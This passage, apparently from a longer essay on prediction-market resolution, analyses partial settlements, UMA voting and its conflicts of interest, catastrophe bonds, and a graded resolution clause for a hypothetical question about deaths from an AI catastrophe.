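People can even use the possibility of annulment to cheat. In Reeves's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. The creator wins if aliens come, and otherwise starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and offers everyone a refund, so the creator risks nothing. A commenter describes a subtler version, in which a trader notices an ambiguity, says nothing, takes the side with the higher payout and demands a refund if the ruling goes against them.

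Reeves suggests that annulling a question may be fair when the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under either answer. A chemical leak that kills 100 people fails this test, because people argue about whether an event was a catastrophe only after something bad has happened. A site that annuls such questions therefore refunds people who bet against a catastrophe when they were wrong, and lets them keep their winnings in years when nothing happens.

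His case against annulment is therefore strong for disasters, but he leaves the 75% to the judgement of the creator, who may have a bet on the market. Manifold has since become stricter about both percentages and annulment. It generally recommends a full yes or no, advises creators to choose a percentage only with a good justification, and allows only its moderators and staff to annul.

### Did Cardi B perform?

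The best-known partial settlement of 2026 concerned the rapper Cardi B. During Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on 8 February, she appeared on a porch set with several other celebrities, danced and mouthed the words of a song. She had no microphone, and it was unclear whether she was singing. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that people had traded more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform, and more than $10 million on a similar contract at Polymarket, another prediction market.

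*Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces Kalshi's rules, which conflicted on whether dancing counted as performing. One passage defined "performs" as including dancing, but a later list of exclusions included dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. More than half an hour after the show, people were still trading millions of dollars on whether Cardi B had performed, even though the show had been televised.

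Kalshi then suspended trading, invoked a rule for ambiguous outcomes and settled at the last traded price, paying $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No contract. One trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that the trader received $1,300 instead of $5,000 and wanted the remaining $3,700. The $1,300 corresponds to 5,000 Yes contracts at $0.26 each.

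Another argument for Yes was that, read closely, the contract's list of exclusions defined "a performance", and nobody doubted that Bad Bunny gave one. On this reading, Cardi B only had to "perform" as a guest in it, and dancing was enough. Kalshi told CBS News that its rules clearly counted singing and dancing but not dancing in the background, and that the uncertainty was about whether she sang. This does not quite fit the notice to traders, which described the ambiguity as whether her appearance was a "qualifying 'performance'".

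Polymarket's contract required her to perform "live and in person" but did not define "perform". Someone proposed Yes and someone else disputed it, but the contract finally resolved to Yes, according to the law firm Steptoe. The regulator distanced itself from the matter, noting that it doesn't write the rulebooks for such markets.

Arguably, Polymarket should have settled partway and Kalshi should not have. It is borderline whether a background dancer "performs" in the ordinary sense, so Polymarket had some grounds for a partial result, yet it paid Yes in full. Kalshi's problems were that two passages contradicted each other and that it didn't know whether Cardi B sang. Neither problem makes it 26% true that she performed, and a recording from a microphone near her might have settled whether she sang.

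The $0.26 was the price when trading stopped, and it showed roughly how likely traders thought Kalshi was to rule for Yes. The price had moved up and down all evening, so a pause ten minutes earlier or later could have produced a different payout for the same dance. A degree of truth would have changed only if traders had learned something new about what she did.

Settling at the last price also creates bad incentives. If traders expect it, nobody gains by correcting a mistaken price, because someone who buys at 26 cents gets 26 cents back, however wrong that price was. A trader with a large position also has a reason to push the price just before the pause. One who holds 100,000 Yes contracts and raises the price by ten cents gains $10,000, less the cost of moving the market.

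The same thing would happen with the invented question. Suppose the site has no published scale, and after 100 confirmed deaths traders see a one-in-four chance that the judge will say yes. The price settles near $0.25. If the site then pays the last price, a guess about the judge becomes the official measure of how catastrophic the accident was. If the site had published its scale, traders would not have had to guess a ruling, and the price would have moved to about $0.33 as soon as the toll was known.

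### Fifty–fifty

Polymarket leaves its disputes to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the answer. Under Polymarket's current rules, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else can dispute it within two hours. After two disputes, the question goes to a vote.

Voters can choose yes, no, "too early" or "unknown". UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide for voters, gives "unknown" a default value of 0.5, so each side gets half. Its example is whether the weather was nice on 6 January 2022, a vague question that no further evidence would settle. But Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3*, an unofficial handbook, limits the half payout to cases without objective, verifiable information and says it should not be used to fix unclear wording or as a compromise.

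On either account, 0.5 means "no answer". A warm, dry day with some wind would get the same 0.5 as a cold, wet day with one sunny hour, and a contract would pay 50 cents whether 100 or 1,000 people died.

The fixed payout also gives traders a reason to campaign for a half payout. Someone who buys Yes at 5 cents would receive ten times what they paid, without having to show that the event happened. *Understanding P3* says that people in controversial markets push for this result even when it isn't appropriate, and that prices often settle around 50 cents when traders expect it.

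Voters seldom choose the partial answer, "unknown". *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Only 68, about 2%, ended in "unknown", while 54% ended in "too early". The rest ended in full answers, including some on questions where there was a good case for a partial one. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's American platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers. A platform can open gradually, so this question was closer to a matter of degree than the one about Cardi B's dance.

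### Predicting the judges

When the criteria leave room for judgement, forecasters start to predict how the judges will decide. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) describes a Polymarket contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. Nicolás Maduro's government announced that he had won, but the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost. The contract relied primarily on "official information from Venezuela" but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. In the days after the election, the price of a Maduro win fell from 84% to 57%, and the market then resolved to his opponent. At least one drop in the price probably came from the US government's announcement that the opposition had won, which wasn't official information from Venezuela but might influence the UMA voters who would decide the resolution.

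A price like that is hard to use because a reader who sees it fall can't tell whether traders have learned something about the election or about the judges. The problem may be worse for AI questions. A commenter on the same post guessed that a third of those on Metaculus, and two thirds on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than ten percentage points. These are one person's guesses, but his examples are ordinary, such as benchmark questions that don't specify whether a model may search the web.

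*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a clearer case. About $12 million of contracts depended on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5% without any new reports of a call, apparently because someone who controlled about a tenth of the votes had announced a vote for Yes in an online chat. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the contract resolved to No.

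UMA encourages this kind of herding, because voters on the losing side lose part of their stake to those on the winning side. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares the arrangement to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges pick the contestant they expect the other judges to pick. The arrangement works well when the truth is obvious, since everyone expects everyone else to vote for it. When the answer isn't obvious, as with a borderline catastrophe, voters may instead follow whoever holds the most tokens. At the time of the survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes.

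### Judges with money on the answer

Some of the voters also bet. Devor took a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had settled and found that in 36 of them at least one voter held a live bet on the outcome. In all 36, the vote matched the bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found a lower figure, about one dispute in five. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The two analyses covered different sets of disputes and may have differed in how they matched voters to bettors.

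Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is No will both bet and vote No, so a match between vote and bet doesn't prove dishonesty. UMA's founder told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any result, and Polymarket pointed out that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year. One voter, whom a UMA group expelled over allegations of market manipulation, defended conflicted voting by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Expertise does matter, but a site can pay knowledgeable people who don't bet.

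Penalties for wrong votes are Polymarket's main safeguard, and they are weakest for vague questions. Liu and colleagues design a system in which a higher reviewer can overrule a vote and confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly. They grant that this makes no sense for an ambiguous market, because it has no correct answer. A published scale would help. If the scale gives 1,000 deaths a degree of truth of 0.667, anyone can check that a judge who reports 0.9 has made a mistake.

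*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) has each judge vote yes or no and sets the outcome to the fraction who vote yes. If three judges in ten call the accident a catastrophe, a Yes share pays 30 cents. Every question then has a definite result, however badly it is worded, and traders openly forecast the judges' votes. This also limits the harm a corrupt judge can do, since one judge in ten can change a share's payout by only ten cents, whereas under majority rule one judge may be able to change it by a whole dollar.

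The judges still need a reason to vote honestly, and paying them a flat amount for agreeing with each other doesn't provide one. Suppose a judge who thinks an accident was a catastrophe sees a 40% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will vote yes, and a judge who thinks it wasn't sees a 20% chance. The table compares a flat $10 for agreement with the method Freeman and colleagues propose, which pays more for agreeing on the less expected answer. Here it pays $7 when both vote yes, $3 when both vote no and nothing when they differ.

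| Judge's real view | Flat reward, honest vote | Flat reward, dishonest vote | Weighted reward, honest vote | Weighted reward, dishonest vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | $4.00 | $6.00 | $2.80 | $1.80 |
| Not a catastrophe | $8.00 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $1.40 |

A judge who thinks it was a catastrophe earns more by denying it under the flat reward, whereas under the weighted reward both judges earn an extra dollar by being honest. But a judge who holds 100 Yes shares gains $10 by switching a vote to yes, so the rewards would have to be at least ten times larger to outweigh that. Freeman and colleagues would pay for them out of trading fees. The method becomes expensive when judges hold large stakes, or when a judge's own opinion is little help in predicting the others', which is likely for vague questions.

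The fraction is also only as good as the choice of judges. If each judge has a sharp cut-off in mind, the fraction who say yes is the share of their cut-offs that the event passes. This resembles the supervaluationist's degree of truth, but ten insurers would give a different fraction from ten defence officials for the same accident.

Language models could replace the voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best matched UMA's ruling in 89.6% of cases, and another gave the same answer in all three of its runs 96% of the time. Today's models would probably do better. But UMA's rulings were themselves disputed, so a model that matches them may still be wrong. One dispute was over whether President Zelenskyy's dark jacket, shirt and trousers counted as a "suit", and UMA's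 ruling of No angered many traders. A model is cheap to run and has no bets on the outcome. When a question depends on a vague word, however, a model would be consistent because it applied the same cut-off each time, and someone would still have to defend that cut-off.

### Panels and medians

A panel can grade a forecast instead of voting yes or no on it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published a decade earlier. They used a five-step scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Fewer than half of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", whereas Kurzweil had put his own success rate at 86%. The volunteers also graded the same predictions differently, even though they could all look up what had happened by 2009.

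Five steps let raters express partial success, but the middle one, "cannot decide", is an unreliable measure of how true a prediction is. It covers both a rater who lacks evidence and one who has all the evidence and finds the prediction half true. If a site converts the steps to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, it repeats Polymarket's mistake of using 0.5 for ignorance. A site could avoid this by letting raters abstain and reserving the middle step for predictions they find half true.

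A question settled partway also needs a rule for combining the raters' grades. Suppose five raters grade the accident with 100 deaths at 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.40 and the median is 0.25. If the rater who gave 0.5 has a bet on Yes and raises that grade to 1, the mean rises to 0.50 but the median stays the same. The usual reason to prefer a median is that extreme grades affect it less.

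But a single rater can change the median a lot when a panel splits. If three raters give 1 and two give 0, the median is 1. If one of the three switches to 0, the median falls to 0, while the mean falls only from 0.6 to 0.4. The mean is probably better for a panel with honest disagreements and no money at stake. If some raters may have bets, the median is safer as long as the grades are spread out. The site could also discard the highest and lowest grades and average the rest, which gives 0.33 in the first example.

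Panels are most useful before the question opens. A site could have 20 people grade a list of invented accidents, combine their grades into a scale and publish it. The raters would not know which grade would help which trader. After the event, the judge would only have to establish the toll and the cause.

### What catastrophe bonds show

Insurance markets have settled large sums by formula for years. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to the insured country or company. The payout on many of these bonds depends on a physical measurement, so nobody has to assess the damage or decide whether the event was a catastrophe.

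Mexico had such a bond when Hurricane Patricia struck its Pacific coast in October 2015. The payout depended on the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is usually lower in stronger hurricanes. If a storm came ashore in the area covered, investors would lose half of their $100 million at 932 millibars or less, and all of it at 920 or less. An early estimate of Patricia's pressure at landfall was 920, which pointed to a full payout. Months later, after reviewing the data, the US National Hurricane Center put it at 932, and Mexico received $50 million.

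The half payout worked as a graded outcome should, since a severe storm that wasn't the worst possible produced a middling payment under terms both sides had accepted years before. The grading also reduced the effect of the revised estimate. With a single threshold at 920 millibars, the same 12 millibars would have made the difference between a full payout and none.

The steps were still arbitrary. Patricia's final pressure figure was exactly at the threshold for the half payout. One millibar higher would have ruled that payout out, and meteorologists can't measure a hurricane's pressure at landfall that precisely. Air pressure is also an imperfect guide to harm, since Patricia was extremely strong but came ashore in a thinly populated area.

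Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, despite serious damage, because the air pressure had not fallen low enough in the zones defined in the contract. When the far stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the bond paid out its full $150 million. Both results followed the contract, but only the second seemed fair to most people.

A forecasting site can remove the jumps in payout by using a curve instead of steps. Suppose traders hold a million Yes shares, and the site pays a third of a dollar per share once deaths reach 100, two thirds at 1,000 and a full dollar at 10,000. The thousandth death then moves about $333,000 from No traders to Yes traders. On the smooth invented scale, it moves about $145, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. Basing the payout on deaths also avoids the mismatch between air pressure and harm.

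Formulas also have a weakness, because people may try to influence their inputs. Polymarket settles bets on short-term price movements from an automatic feed of average prices, so the same data always give the same result. But Liu and colleagues cite research on traders who manipulate such settlements by moving market prices near the deadline. Traders can't change a death toll that way, but a government embarrassed by an accident may undercount the dead, so the question writer should decide beforehand whose count to use.

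### A clause for the invented question

The following clause applies these lessons to the question "Will AI cause a catastrophe, measured in deaths, before 2031?" The site publishes the clause before anyone forecasts.

1. This question resolves to a number from 0 to 1. If an event kills D people, the number is (log10 D − 1)/3, rounded to three decimal places. It is 0 for 10 deaths or fewer and 1 for 10,000 or more.
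2. An event counts if it begins before 1 January 2031 and the official investigation names an AI system as the main cause.
3. D is the number of people who, according to that investigation, died from the event within 12 months. Deaths from the same failure of the same system belong to one event, wherever they occur.
4. If the investigation gives a range, D is the square root of the lowest figure times the highest.
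5. If several events count, the site uses the one with the most deaths. If none does, the question resolves to 0.
6. If an event may count but no official investigation has reported on it by 1 January 2033, three reviewers decide the cause by majority vote and take D from the median of the published official counts. If there are no such counts, the site annuls the question.
7. Reviewers may not hold a position in this market. Neither they nor the site may change the formula.
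8. A Yes share pays the resolved number in dollars and a No share pays the rest of the dollar. The market price plays no part in the resolution.

Suppose in March 2029 an AI system that runs a region's water treatment adds the wrong dose of a chemical, and people fall ill in four towns. A year later, official investigators conclude that the system was the main cause and count 1,000 deaths within 12 months. The four towns count as one event under the third rule. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the question resolves to (3 − 1)/3, or 0.667. If the forecaster in the invented case bought 100 Yes shares at her price of 10.3 cents, she paid $10.30 and receives $66.70. Someone with 100 No shares receives $33.30.

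The health ministry, which also counts people who died later, puts the toll at 1,150. That figure would have given 0.687, but the judge uses the investigation's count because the clause specifies it. If the investigators had reported only that between 500 and 2,000 people died, the fourth rule would again have given 1,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows what 100 Yes shares would pay under this clause and three other rules, and what would happen if the investigators removed one person from the toll.

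| Rule | 1,000 deaths | 999 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Model clause | $66.70 | $66.70 |
| Steps at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths | $100 | $0 |
| Fifty–fifty for unclear cases | $50 | $50 |

The clause still contains some jumps. If the investigators had named a careless engineer as the main cause instead of the AI system, the result would have dropped from 0.667 to 0. The deadline creates another jump, since an accident on December 31, 2030 counts in full and one the next morning doesn't count. The site could soften the first jump by counting only the deaths that the system's error caused, as in the earlier method. The deadline can stay sharp, because a court or a forecaster can check a date without judging what a word means.
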